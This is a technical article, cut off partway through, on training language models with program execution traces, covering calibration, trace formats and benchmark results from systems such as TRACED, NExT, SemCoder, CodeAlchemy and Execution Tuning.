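# Training language models on execution traces to build program world models

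## What an execution trace is, and what it means to be uncertain about a program's output

An execution trace records, in order, each line that a program executed and the program state after it. The program state is the values of all variables and the current place in the code at a given moment. Programmers have long collected traces for debugging. In recent years researchers have also used them to train large language models, which learn to continue a text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model trained on enough traces can predict what a piece of code will do without running it, and it attaches a probability to each prediction. When someone has to judge code before running it, it matters whether those probabilities can be trusted, which is a separate question from how often the predictions are right.

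A short Python function shows what a trace contains.

```python
1  def f(n):
2      s = 0
3      for i in range(n):
4          s = s*2 + i
5      return s
```

In the call `f(4)` the loop runs for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and line 4 sets s to 0, 1, 4 and 11 in turn. The full trace, leaving out n, which stays at 4:

| Executed line | i | s | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: `s = 0` | not yet set | 0 | 3 |
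| 3: `for i in range(n)` | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4: `s = s*2 + i` | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 (no values left) | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 5: `return s` | 3 | 11 | none: the call returns 11 |

That trace records eleven executed lines for a five-line function. In general, `f(n)` executes 2n + 3 lines, so a trace can be far longer than the code that produces it.

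Python makes these records easy to collect. A programmer passes a function, called the tracer, to `sys.settrace`, and the interpreter calls it at each event in the run. According to the *sys* entry in the Python documentation, each call passes three arguments: the current frame (the interpreter's record of a function call in progress, with its local variables and current line), the name of the event, and an extra value that depends on the event. For `f(4)`, the tracer receives a "call" event on entry, eleven "line" events, and a "return" event with the value 11. A line event comes just before the line runs, so the line's effect is visible only at the next event. At the last event for line 4, `s` is still 4, and its new value, 11, appears at the next event, when the interpreter is back at line 3.

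### From code as text to a world model

*What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux et al., 2025) points out that the code datasets used to train language models typically treat programs as static strings and rarely use information about their execution. A model trained only on the source of `f` can learn that `return s` is a likely last line, but the number 11 appears nowhere in the file, so the model isn't trained to compute it. When the trace follows the source, the model must also predict the executed lines and the states, and every wrong value for `s` raises the training loss. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) applied this on a large scale, with traces of over 120 million Python functions.

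Each row of a trace is then an example of one function, which *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) writes as P: S × A → S. Here S is the set of program states, A is the set of actions, and P gives the next state for a state and an action. A model that has learned such a transition function is a world model, or a code world model if the function describes programs. In CWM the action is the Python statement about to run, while in Beck and colleagues' system it is a debugger command. For example, given the state i = 2, s = 1 and the action `s = s*2 + i`, P gives s = 4 and a return to line 3. A whole run consists of applying P repeatedly, each time to the state it last produced.

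P is strictly a function only if the state holds everything the next step depends on. Recorded states often leave some of this out. For example, the CWM team disregards global variables and external side effects, so a line that reads a global counter can lead from one recorded state to several different successors. This doesn't happen in `f`, because n alone determines its trace.

### Uncertainty about an answer that is already fixed

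Given the source of `f` and the rules of Python, `f(1000)` has exactly one value. A person reading the function for the first time does not know that value, because working it out line by line takes 2,003 steps. They may still see that it is odd, since the last pass through line 4 doubles s and adds 999. With more thought they may notice that `f(n)` always equals 2ⁿ − n − 1 (doubling that and adding n gives the same formula for n + 1), which makes the loop unnecessary. They learn these things through more computation, without any new facts about the world.

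Language models are in a similar position, with a tighter limit on computation. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) observes that a standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation in each pass. It can't do more for a hard problem than for an easy one before it starts to answer. Writing out the trace lets the model do more computation, but each written step is a prediction that could be wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all eleven steps of `f(4)` will be right about 90% of the time.

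Philosophers and computer scientists call this condition logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from known premises. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces it with the example of a computer running a known algorithm. An observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and they can remove it only by looking at the coin. An observer who knows the input can still be logically uncertain about the output if they have not had time to work out what the program does with it, and they can resolve this by reasoning alone.

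Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The value of `f(1000)` is a truth of arithmetic, so everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of all 302 digits of `f(1000)` as of 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody with finite time can meet that standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues collect more modest ones. For example, a reasoner that sees that two claims about an output exclude each other should give them probabilities that sum to no more than 1, even before it can evaluate the program. Language models meet this standard for complete answers to a given prompt, because the probabilities of those answers cannot sum to more than 1. But nothing in their design forces the probability of "11" as an immediate answer to agree with its probability at the end of a written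 trace.

### Calibration belongs to a class of predictions

Another of those standards is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a reasoner is calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Someone without time for the arithmetic might give a probability of one third to the claim that `f(1000)` is divisible by 3. The claim is false, but a single outcome can't show whether that probability was calibrated. Unlike tossing a coin again, running the program again gives the same result every time, so the frequency has to be measured over other claims given the same probability.

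Suppose the same person assigns a probability of 1/3 to "`f(n)` is divisible by 3" for every n from 1 to 600. Of the 600 claims, 200 are true, so the person is perfectly calibrated over the full set. But all 100 claims about multiples of 6 are true, so for those 1/3 is far too low. Calling someone calibrated therefore means little without saying which predictions were included. Researchers usually group predictions by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of correct answers in each group.

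Calibration alone is also a weak property. A person who works out each remainder and answers 0 or 1 is calibrated too, and far more useful. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a reasoner can cheat by giving 80% to claims it is sure of, which raises the share of its 80% claims that are true. They also describe a case in which good probabilities look badly calibrated. The claims come in ever larger blocks, and the parity of one unpredictable digit of π settles every claim in a block. The right credence for each claim is 50%, but after a block of a billion true claims the record looks very poor. Predictions about code can be correlated in the same way. A model with a wrong idea of one library function will tend to fail on every program that calls it, so a thousand such programs provide much less evidence about its calibration than a thousand unrelated ones.

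### Why training rewards honest probabilities

Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a yes-or-no question with answer y (1 or 0) and stated probability v, this is

ℓ(y, v) = y log(1/v) + (1 − y) log(1/(1 − v)).

When a model cannot tell a set of cases apart, it assigns the same probability v to yes in each. If the answer is yes in a fraction p of them, the average loss is p log(1/v) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − v)). Its derivative with respect to v, −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), is zero at v = p, where the loss is lowest. For p = 0.8, using natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.50 at v = 0.8, 0.69 at v = 0.5, and 0.93 at v = 0.99. A loss that is minimized by stating the true probability is called a proper scoring rule, or proper loss.

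The correct output of `f(1000)` is fixed, so a perfect predictor would always give it probability 1. The familiar argument that the best possible predictor is calibrated therefore describes a model with no uncertainty left. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) study the realistic case of a model that falls well short of this, and consider corrections that depend only on its stated probability. For example, if a model's 90% claims come true 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers its loss. They prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its expected loss, and they prove an approximate version for corrections that vary smoothly with the stated probability. A deep network could carry out a smooth correction with a few more layers, so they suggest, as a heuristic, that a well-trained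 network has already made this easy improvement.

This can fail in several ways. A model family may be too limited to express the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, is severely miscalibrated at its own optimum. The loss also has to be low on fresh data. The same researchers attribute the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers to training that fitted small datasets exactly, which left a large gap between training loss and test loss. Fresh data here means data from the same distribution, so training on traces of ordinary short functions does not push a model toward calibrated probabilities on very different programs.

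Another gap is specific to long outputs. During training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step (teacher forcing), so it is pushed to be calibrated about the next value given a correct trace so far. In use, it builds on its own guesses. Some evidence suggests that calibration still carries over from tokens to whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base language models (those trained only to predict text) are remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, at least on a sampling-based measure. Its explanation builds on the same link between calibration and low loss.

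### Early systems and CRUXEval

Attempts to teach execution to neural networks are older than large language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, to read short Python programs one character at a time and write the result. One sample program adds 920 to 8584 eight times, then adds two constants, and the target is 25011. The network learned only from programs and their answers, and its accuracy was measured with teacher forcing, meaning it received the correct earlier digits before predicting each new one. Nye and colleagues trained a model of about 137 billion parameters to write the trace into a scratchpad, a space for intermediate states before the answer. On small synthetic programs its accuracy was 41.5%, against 20% for direct answers. On human-written problems the scratchpad did worse at first, with 5% of tasks solved against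 10%. It did better once the training data included traces of some 17,000 programs that the model had written, and with further trace data it reached 26.6%. *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CodeExecutor, a much smaller model trained to generate whole traces, starting with about 9 million single-line examples and moving up to 2.8 million altered contest programs. On unseen contest problems it got 48% of outputs and 33% of complete traces right, while OpenAI's code model Codex got 17% of outputs right.

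Each of these groups tested on different programs. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) supplied a common benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with an input and the output it produces. The language model Code Llama 34B wrote the candidate functions. Gu and colleagues then filtered out those with heavy arithmetic, randomness or side effects, so that a good programmer could solve each item mentally in about a minute. The model being tested either predicts what the function returns on the given input (CRUXEval-O) or finds any input that yields the given output (CRUXEval-I).

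One item is a function that takes a string and applies `rstrip("a")`, then `rstrip("e")`. Each call removes all copies of its character from the end of the string. On the input "xxxxaaee", the first call changes nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is the result of making the calls in the opposite order. When asked instead for an input that produces "xxxxaa", it correctly gave "xxxxaae".

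GPT-4 got 63% on output prediction when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned in writing first. By September 2025 Meta's CWM had reached 94.3%, which leaves little room to distinguish strong models on this benchmark. These scores count only correct answers, so a model could reach any of them whether its probabilities were well calibrated or badly inflated.

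## Semantics-aware code models: TRACED, NExT, SemCoder and training on symbolic traces

The scratchpad models and CodeExecutor had to write exact values, so one wrong digit made an answer wrong. Three systems introduced between June 2023 and June 2024 use traces differently. TRACED predicts broad categories of values, NExT reads the trace of a completed run, and SemCoder explains a run in prose. The models' probabilities therefore apply to a range of values in TRACED, a bug fix in NExT, and the wording of an explanation in SemCoder.

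### Predicting ranges instead of exact values

*TRACED* (Ding, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) argues that exact values make a poor training target because they vary so much that a model tends to memorize particular cases, and because many of them carry no useful information about the program. It therefore sorts values into 30 categories. An integer from 1 to 10,000 is "Positive Regular", a larger one is "Positive Large", and zero has its own category. For each line, *TRACED* keeps only the values after the line's last execution, and it also records which lines never ran.

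TRACED uses C programs, but its labeling scheme also applies to `f`. In `f(4)`, line 4 sets s to 0, 1, 4 and 11, and the scheme keeps only the label Positive Regular. The results of `f(2)` through `f(13)` all get this label. `f(13)` returns 8,178, and `f(14)` returns 16,369, which is too large for the label. In `f(0)` the loop body never runs, so s on line 4 gets the label "not executed" and an unknown value.

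TRACED is a small encoder, with about 110 million parameters. As an encoder, it processes the whole program and its input at once and makes a prediction for each variable. Ding and colleagues started from UnixCoder, an existing code model, and trained it further on 121,319 traces of solutions to 1,805 programming-contest problems. They used the traces only as training labels, never as model input. The model had to fill in hidden pieces of code, predict each variable's category, and predict whether the variable's line ran.

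The group then fine-tuned TRACED and UnixCoder on examples of the test task. On 95 unseen contest problems, TRACED correctly predicted every branch of a run in 71.6% of cases and every value category in 49.2%, compared with 63.7% and 39.3% for UnixCoder. Some of this gain came from training on more C code. A version trained on the same programs without trace labels reached 65.6% and 43.0%, so the labels account for about six points on each measure. Versions that learned exact values predicted branches less accurately than versions that learned value categories.

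TRACED also did slightly better than UnixCoder at finding programs with the same behavior (91.2 against 89.5) and at detecting vulnerable code, where it gained 0.6 to 3 points on three datasets. Ding and colleagues give no results on these tasks for the version without trace labels.

One example in TRACED is a C program that reads a variable `n` before giving it a value. In the recorded run, `n` held −32,767, and the model correctly predicted the category "Negative Large". But C does not specify what such a variable contains, so the code and input don't determine its value. A well-calibrated model would therefore spread its probability over several categories. TRACED does produce a probability for each category, since it is trained with cross-entropy, but it was evaluated only on whether its top choice was right.

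### Reading a real trace to repair a program

Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, put the trace in the model's input. Their task was program repair: given a faulty program, its tests and a trace of each test, the model explains what is wrong and writes a corrected version. The trace appears as comments beside the code. For `f(4)` it looks like this:

```python
def f(n):                 # (0) n=4;
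    s = 0                 # (1) s=0;
    for i in range(n):    # (2) i=0; (4) i=1; ...; (8) i=3;
        s = s*2 + i       # (3) NO_CHANGE; (5) s=1; ...; (9) s=11;
    return s              # (10) __return__=11
```

The numbers in brackets give the order of execution. Each comment lists only the variables that changed, and `NO_CHANGE` marks a step that changed none. If a line ran more than three times, the format keeps only the first two states and the last, so this example omits the state s = 4. With this format, 95% of the group's repair tasks fit into 2,048 tokens, compared with 60% for the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues.

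Suppose `f` was meant to add up the numbers below `n`, so a test expects `f(4)` to return 6. A good explanation would be that `s` reaches 11 because each pass doubles the running total, and the fix would be `s = s + i`.

Nobody had written such explanations for the 10,047 faulty Python programs in the training set, so Ni and colleagues had the model, Google's PaLM 2-L, generate them. In each of ten rounds, it wrote explanations and fixes for the problems that were hard for it, usually 32 attempts per problem. The group ran the fixes, kept the attempts that passed all tests, and trained the original model on them. This filter doesn't check the explanation, so a wrong one is kept if the fix works. The explanations still improved. When human raters compared three models on 104 tasks, they chose the trained model's explanation as the best in 32.7% of cases, the original model's in 6.7%, and GPT-3.5's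 in 34.6%.

The share of programs that the model repaired on its first attempt rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. A model trained the same way without traces reached 44.1%, so traces accounted for only about five of the 26 points gained. On a second set of 164 repair problems, which the model had not trained on, it scored 42.5% with traces and 38.1% without. The gap was wider for models that wrote the fix directly, with no explanation, which scored 44.5% with traces and 31.4% without.

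A model that can read `__return__=11` in a trace doesn't need to predict what `f(4)` returns, so these results provide little evidence about whether it can judge code before it runs. In the closest test, Ni and colleagues trained the model with traces and then tested it without them. It repaired 40.8% of programs, well above the original model's 19.0% without traces, but below the 44.1% of a model trained and tested without traces.

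### Explaining a run in words

Yangruibo Ding, first author of TRACED, also led *SemCoder* (2024), which trains a model to describe a program's execution in words. It starts from the 6.7-billion-parameter base version of DeepSeekCoder, an open code model. The training data combine programming problems and their solutions with "forward monologues" and "backward monologues". GPT-4o-mini, a larger commercial model, wrote the solutions and the monologues.

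A forward monologue describes execution from input to output. For `f(4)`, it might explain that s starts at 0, stays at 0 on the first pass because i is 0, then becomes 1, 4 and 11, and that the function returns 11.

A backward monologue works back from the output to a possible input. If `f` returned 11, the last pass computed 2s + i = 11, so i was odd. It can't have been 1, because s would then have been 5 after the pass with i = 0, which doubles s and so can't give an odd number. If i was 3, s was 4 before the last pass, and the earlier totals were 1, 0 and 0, which fits n = 4. Often more than one input is possible, as with `f(0)` and `f(1)`, which both return 0. The two kinds of monologue match the two halves of CRUXEval, one of the benchmarks used to test SemCoder.

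Prose monologues make the model's probabilities harder to interpret than symbolic traces do. In a trace, the model's uncertainty after `s=` is about the value of `s`. In a monologue, the same thing can be worded in many ways, so a low probability for the next word may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the program. SemCoder's training data also mix monologues with ordinary coding problems, so comparing SemCoder with its base model can't show which kind of data helped.

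### A controlled comparison

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, tested several of these ideas under the same conditions. They collected pairs of faulty and corrected Python programs from a set of contest problems, ran them, and converted each trace into five formats: those of CodeExecutor and NExT, two versions of SemCoder's prose, and a shortened CodeExecutor format that leaves out unchanged variables. They fine-tuned the base models DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on this repair data, and trained a control version of each on the same repairs without the traces. They then fine-tuned all versions on coding and reasoning data from the SemCoder project.

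These are the results for the control and two of the formats, in percent. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and MBPP-R consists of faulty solutions to them.

| Base model | Traces in repair data | Repair (MBPP-R) | Code generation (MBPP) | CRUXEval-I | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | none (control) | 39.2 | 75.9 | 61.9 | 56.6 |
| | NExT format | 37.6 | 76.7 | 61.3 | 54.2 |
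| | SemCoder format | 40.5 | 76.4 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | none (control) | 29.1 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| | NExT format | 29.1 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 52.8 |
| | SemCoder format | 29.4 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 2 | none (control) | 24.9 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| | NExT format | 26.2 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 55.8 |
| | SemCoder format | 26.2 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 56.8 |

Most of the differences are too small to distinguish from sampling error. A CRUXEval score near 55% on 800 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the repair scores, which come from 378 tasks, have standard errors of more than 2 points. The SemCoder format beat the control on repair for all three models, but by 1.3 points at most. The NExT format did slightly worse than the control on output prediction for all three.

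Wang and colleagues also report that training without traces gave the best code generation in seven of nine cases. That count overstates the case against traces because it includes models that were not trained on the repair data. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, Llama scored 27.3% before fine-tuning, 8.4% after fine-tuning without traces (the control), and between 9.7% and 16.0% after fine-tuning with them. Fine-tuning itself caused most of the drop, and the models trained with traces lost less than the control. For DeepSeek-Coder, however, four of the five trace formats did worse than the control.

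One reason these results look so different from those of the earlier papers is the comparison each paper reports first. NExT's headline gain of 26 points is over the untrained model, but its own control already shows that traces contributed about five points.

Another factor is whether the model reads the trace or writes it. In the main experiments, the trace was part of the input, so the model didn't have to predict it, but it then had to make predictions on CRUXEval without a trace. Wang and colleagues also trained versions to write the SemCoder text themselves. With one of the two SemCoder variants, Llama's score on output prediction rose from 54.0% to 60.2%, but DeepSeek-Coder's rose by less than a point and Gemma's fell from 57.5% to 52.1%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that models that predict full traces don't necessarily do better on other coding tasks.

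The shared second stage may also have hidden an effect of the traces, because it probably taught every model, including the control, to reason about program execution. DeepSeek-Coder's score on CRUXEval-O rose from 40.4% to 55.4% even without the repair data, which left less for traces to add. The dataset was also small. The repair sets with traces held between 20 and 33 million tokens, and the models saw at most 2,048 tokens of each example. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect at the scale of Meta's CWM, whose developers ran their own ablation.

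The same study briefly examines confidence and concludes that traces made the models more confident without making them correct more often, which would be a bad sign for calibration, but its results don't clearly support this. Compared with the control, uncertainty fell in seven of the fifteen combinations of model and format and rose in the other eight. The tasks also came from a general benchmark of uncertainty in language models, so they don't measure how sure a model is about a program's output.

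### Traces that cover many inputs at once

An ordinary trace describes a single run, whereas symbolic execution analyzes a program for all inputs together. A short C function with two branches shows how symbolic execution works.

```c
int g(int x) {
    if (x > 10)
        return 100 / (x - 20);
    return x + 1;
}
```

A trace of `g(5)` shows the comparison failing and the function returning 6, but it doesn't show that `g(20)` divides by zero. A symbolic execution engine replaces x with an unknown X and follows both branches, which together cover every possible value of x. On the first branch, it records the condition X > 10 and checks whether X − 20 can be zero. Since X = 20 meets the condition, it reports an error. On the second, it records the condition X ≤ 10 and the result X + 1, and finds no error.

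Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, used such records as training text. They ran the Soteria engine on about a million C files and got roughly 34,000 usable traces. From these they selected 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that an error occurs on every possible input, for example because the program reads a variable that was never given a value. The error in `g` would not qualify, because it occurs only when x = 20. They then continued pre-training Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on the selected traces for about ten minutes.

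Their test has 500 C programs, each paired with a property such as "always terminates" or "never accesses invalid memory". The model must decide whether the property holds, and in half the cases it doesn't. Most models are much better at confirming that a property holds than at finding a violation. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, was right on 97.8% of the programs where the property holds and 50.2% of those where it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models, got 98.3% and 92.0%.

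The table shows Qwen3-8B's percent accuracy on each kind of case after different kinds of training. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Further training | Answer | Property holds | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | direct | 90.7 | 49.4 |
| None | with reasoning | 85.4 | 48.0 |
| The 3,208 C files without traces | direct | 87.4 | 40.2 |
| All 34,000 traces | direct | 83.8 | 39.9 |
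| All 34,000 traces | with reasoning | 77.9 | 48.4 |
| 3,208 error traces | direct | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| 3,208 error traces | with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.3 |

Every trace in the selected set ends in an error, so the model may have learned to report errors more often. That would fit its direct answers, which improved by 7.3 points on programs with violations and worsened by 10.7 on programs without one. It doesn't fit the data race results with reasoning. Detection of data races (conflicting accesses to memory by parallel threads) rose from 45.0% to 69.0%, while accuracy on race-free programs barely changed, from 76.5% to 76.0%. Soteria doesn't check for data races, so the model can't have copied this from the traces. A tendency to report errors could also explain the termination results with reasoning, where the model gained 12 points on violations but lost 11.5 on programs that terminate.

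The best version ran out of space before giving a verdict on 13.4% of the tasks, and these count as wrong. Among the tasks it finished, it got 90.8% right where the property holds and 77.1% where it doesn't, compared with 91.2% and 50.8% for the original model answering directly. But the unfinished tasks may well be harder, in which case leaving them out inflates these scores. With all tasks included, overall accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, to 72.7%.

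Bayer and colleagues conclude that the content of the traces caused the improvement, because training on the C files alone made the model worse. But they tested that control only with direct answers, and the largest gain appeared with reasoning. The format of the traces also mattered. Soteria produces web pages with nested sections, and when the group converted them to plain text, the model with reasoning found only 33.2% of violations and left 45% of its answers unfinished.

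### Selective traces in many languages

Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, went for breadth. Their dataset CodeTrace has 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages, which call on more than 5,000 software libraries. They did not record every line. A language model rewrote each program so that it prints a trace message at 15 to 25 chosen points, often only when some condition is met. A version of `f` might print s only when it has grown by more than 5 since the last message. The trace of `f(4)` would then be:

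```text
TRACE:IN:f:n=4
TRACE:VAR:f:i=3,s=11
TRACE:OUT:f:11
```

To predict the second line, a model has to keep track of s through three passes that print nothing.

The group started with 4 million files, ran each one three times, and dropped those whose traces were empty or differed between runs. They put the loss at about 75%, although keeping 1.3 million of 4 million files would mean a loss closer to two-thirds. Nearly all the remaining programs have a single correct trace, so the model gets little practice at spreading its probability over several possible outcomes. Some nondeterministic programs still pass the filter. A program that behaves differently one time in ten gives three matching traces about 73% of the time.

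To measure the effect, Gupta and colleagues continued pre-training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of synthetic code data, with and without CodeTrace in the mixture. The score on TraceEval, their own test of trace prediction, reflects how many pairs of neighboring lines the predicted and real traces share. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Without CodeTrace | With CodeTrace |
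|---|---|---|
| TraceEval | 0.75 | 12.10 |
| CRUXEval-O | 38.5 | 40.8 |
| CRUXEval-I | 37.8 | 37.7 |
| HumanEval (Python generation) | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| MBPP (Python generation) | 31.0 | 38.6 |
| MultiPL-E (Go generation) | 17.8 | 53.6 |

The jump on TraceEval is partly due to format, because the test comes from the same pipeline as the training data and a model that has never seen such messages will rarely reproduce them. The gain on CRUXEval-O is small enough to be chance. Performance on Go improved greatly, but some of the code generation scores are unstable. Gupta and colleagues list one training run twice, with the same data and number of tokens, and its Java score is 23.0% in one place and 0.0% in the other.

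They also trained a model on CodeTrace alone, for 10 billion tokens. It scored 13.55 on TraceEval, higher than the model trained on the mixture, but solved only 0.8% of the MBPP problems. Learning to predict these traces did not make it better at predicting what a short Python function returns. On CRUXEval-O, which tests this, it scored 31.6%, slightly below the 33.4% of a model trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary code.

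## Execution Tuning: which form of trace works best

CodeTrace records only selected moments of a run, so its weak effect on output prediction may come from the form of its traces rather than from traces in general. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had already compared several forms in 2025, using the same collection of runs and nearly always the same starting model. They call their training method Execution Tuning. They also tested whether a model's own confidence is a good enough guide for choosing its path through a long run.

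### Collecting 1.5 million runs

The group extracted functions from ordinary Python code, together with the imports and helper functions they need. Most published code doesn't include the arguments needed to run its functions, so the group prompted Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to write unit tests and took inputs from those. They produced more inputs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically varied values. They then discarded inputs that caused runtime errors and filtered the rest by how many lines they covered and how similar they were to each other. This left about 300,000 functions with an average of six inputs each, or more than 1.5 million runs.

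Discarding the crashes skews the model's probabilities. If almost none of the executions in the training data end in an uncaught exception, the model is trained to treat a crash as nearly impossible, even though the inputs to code in real use are not filtered.

The tracer, built on `sys.settrace`, follows calls into helper functions in the same file but not into imported modules or C code. It records both global and local variables, and it can record the state after every bytecode instruction, one of the small operations that Python translates each line into. The group then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on each form of trace.

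### Three scratchpads for one run

The full scratchpad is the format of Nye and colleagues. The model writes out each executed line, followed by all local variables. The last four lines of `f(4)` look roughly like this:

```text
for i in range(n):    {"n": 4, "s": 4, "i": 3}
s = s*2 + i           {"n": 4, "s": 11, "i": 3}
for i in range(n):    {"n": 4, "s": 11, "i": 3}
return s              11
```

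Such traces soon become too long. Nye and colleagues limited the model to 512 tokens of output, and only 212 of their 500 human-written test problems had traces that fit. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and they also tried a compact scratchpad, which lists only the variables that changed, as in the traces that Ni and colleagues gave their model to read:

```text
for i in range(n):    {"i": 3}
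s = s*2 + i           {"s": 11}
for i in range(n):    {}
return s              11
```

Their own proposal, the dynamic scratchpad, keeps no history at all. The model receives the source code and one state, and predicts the next state. That prediction then replaces the old state in a fresh prompt:

```text
current:    next line 4    n=4, s=4, i=3     loop count 4
predicted:  next line 3    n=4, s=11, i=3    loop count 4
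```

This is the transition function P in its plainest form, but a recorded state may omit something the next step depends on. In a loop over the letters of "aba", the state `c = 'a'` could belong to the first pass or the last, and Python's local variables don't show which. A model with a full scratchpad can count the earlier passes. Because this form has no history, the group added the loop count to the state.

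Each kind of scratchpad can in principle use smaller steps than a line. The documentation for Python's *dis* module describes the instructions, most of which take values from a stack and put results back on it. In Python 3.9, the line `s = s*2 + i` with s = 4 and i = 3 becomes six instructions, followed by a jump back to the top of the loop:

| Instruction | Stack afterward (above the loop's iterator) | s |
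|---|---|---|
| `LOAD_FAST s` | 4 | 4 |
| `LOAD_CONST 2` | 4, 2 | 4 |
| `BINARY_MULTIPLY` | 8 | 4 |
| `LOAD_FAST i` | 8, 3 | 4 |
| `BINARY_ADD` | 11 | 4 |
| `STORE_FAST s` | empty | 11 |

The multiplication and the addition are now separate predictions, and most of the other instructions only move a value. The trace is longer, though, since `f(4)` executes 45 instructions but only 11 lines. The documentation also doesn't guarantee that instructions will stay the same between Python versions, so a model trained at this level may need retraining after an update.

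Armengol-Estapé and colleagues applied the dynamic scratchpad at both the line and instruction levels. Their Line-1 model predicts one line ahead, and their Instruction-1 model predicts one instruction ahead.

### Results on short programs

The group tested output prediction on CRUXEval and on fewer than 100 MBPP functions with nested loops, which run for longer. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs and the average number of steps per run.

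| Form of trace | CRUXEval-O | Steps | MBPP subset | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 49.3 | 1 | 47.3 | 1 |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7 | 10.8 lines | 64.5 | 58.2 lines |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7 | 11.8 lines | 77.4 | 73.9 lines |
| Line-1 | 73.3 | 8.3 lines | 73.1 | 73.8 lines |
| Instruction-1 | 73.5 | 38.8 instructions | 78.5 | 351.3 instructions |

Before this training, Llama got 37.8% on CRUXEval-O. Training on outputs alone added 11.5 points, and training on traces added at least 35. *CWM* has since reported 88% for full trace prediction on the same benchmark. *Execution Tuning*'s best scores are therefore no longer remarkable, but its comparison between formats is still useful.

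On CRUXEval, the one-point difference between the full and compact scratchpads could easily be chance. Line-1 trails them by six points, which is less likely to be chance. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute most of that gap to string indexing, where the Line-1 model has to count characters from the start at every step.

Each function in the MBPP subset counts for more than a percentage point, so only large differences mean much. The largest is the full scratchpad's drop to 64.5%. This format repeats every variable on every line, so a likely reason for the drop is that the longer traces ran out of space.

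Finer steps help only when they split the hard part of a program into smaller pieces. A loop that does arithmetic is easier when the model predicts each operation separately, and Instruction-1 did somewhat better than Line-1 on MBPP. Instruction-1 had no advantage on CRUXEval, where the hard part is often a call such as `rstrip`. Python runs that call in C code, so it is a single step even in a bytecode trace.

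The group also checked whether the intermediate states were right. The full scratchpad produced the right output for 78.7% of the CRUXEval functions, but both the output and the trace were right for only 75.5%. For about 3% of the functions, then, the output was right even though the trace contained a mistake, so a written trace is not always an accurate account of how a program reached its output. For Line-1 the two figures are identical, because it predicts each step from the current state alone and a wrong state seldom leads to the right output.

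Line-1 predicted 96.3% of single states entirely correctly, and Instruction-1 predicted 98.8%. The untrained Llama scored 10.6% and 2.8%, respectively. The full scratchpad model scored only 86.4% per state, although it got more final answers right than Line-1. Its wrong states must therefore be concentrated in a few runs, as happens when one early mistake carries over into every later line. Accuracy per state is therefore a poor way to rank formats.

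### Runs of thousands of lines

CRUXEval functions finish after about ten lines, so the group added three programs whose run length depends on the input, and renamed each one `f` to make it harder to recognize. One counts the steps of the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1. Another computes Fibonacci numbers in a loop. The third increments a four-bit binary counter `n` times, with the bits stored in four true-or-false variables. The inputs were four small numbers (4, 5, 8 and 18) and five larger ones (103, 457, 1127, 2620 and 3038), but the group ran the Fibonacci program only on inputs up to 103.

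The table shows how many inputs each model solved. Its last two rows concern a model that can skip lines.

| Model | Collatz (of 9) | Binary counter (of 9) | Fibonacci (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Full scratchpad | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Line-1 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Line-n, most confident jump | 8 | 1 | 5 |
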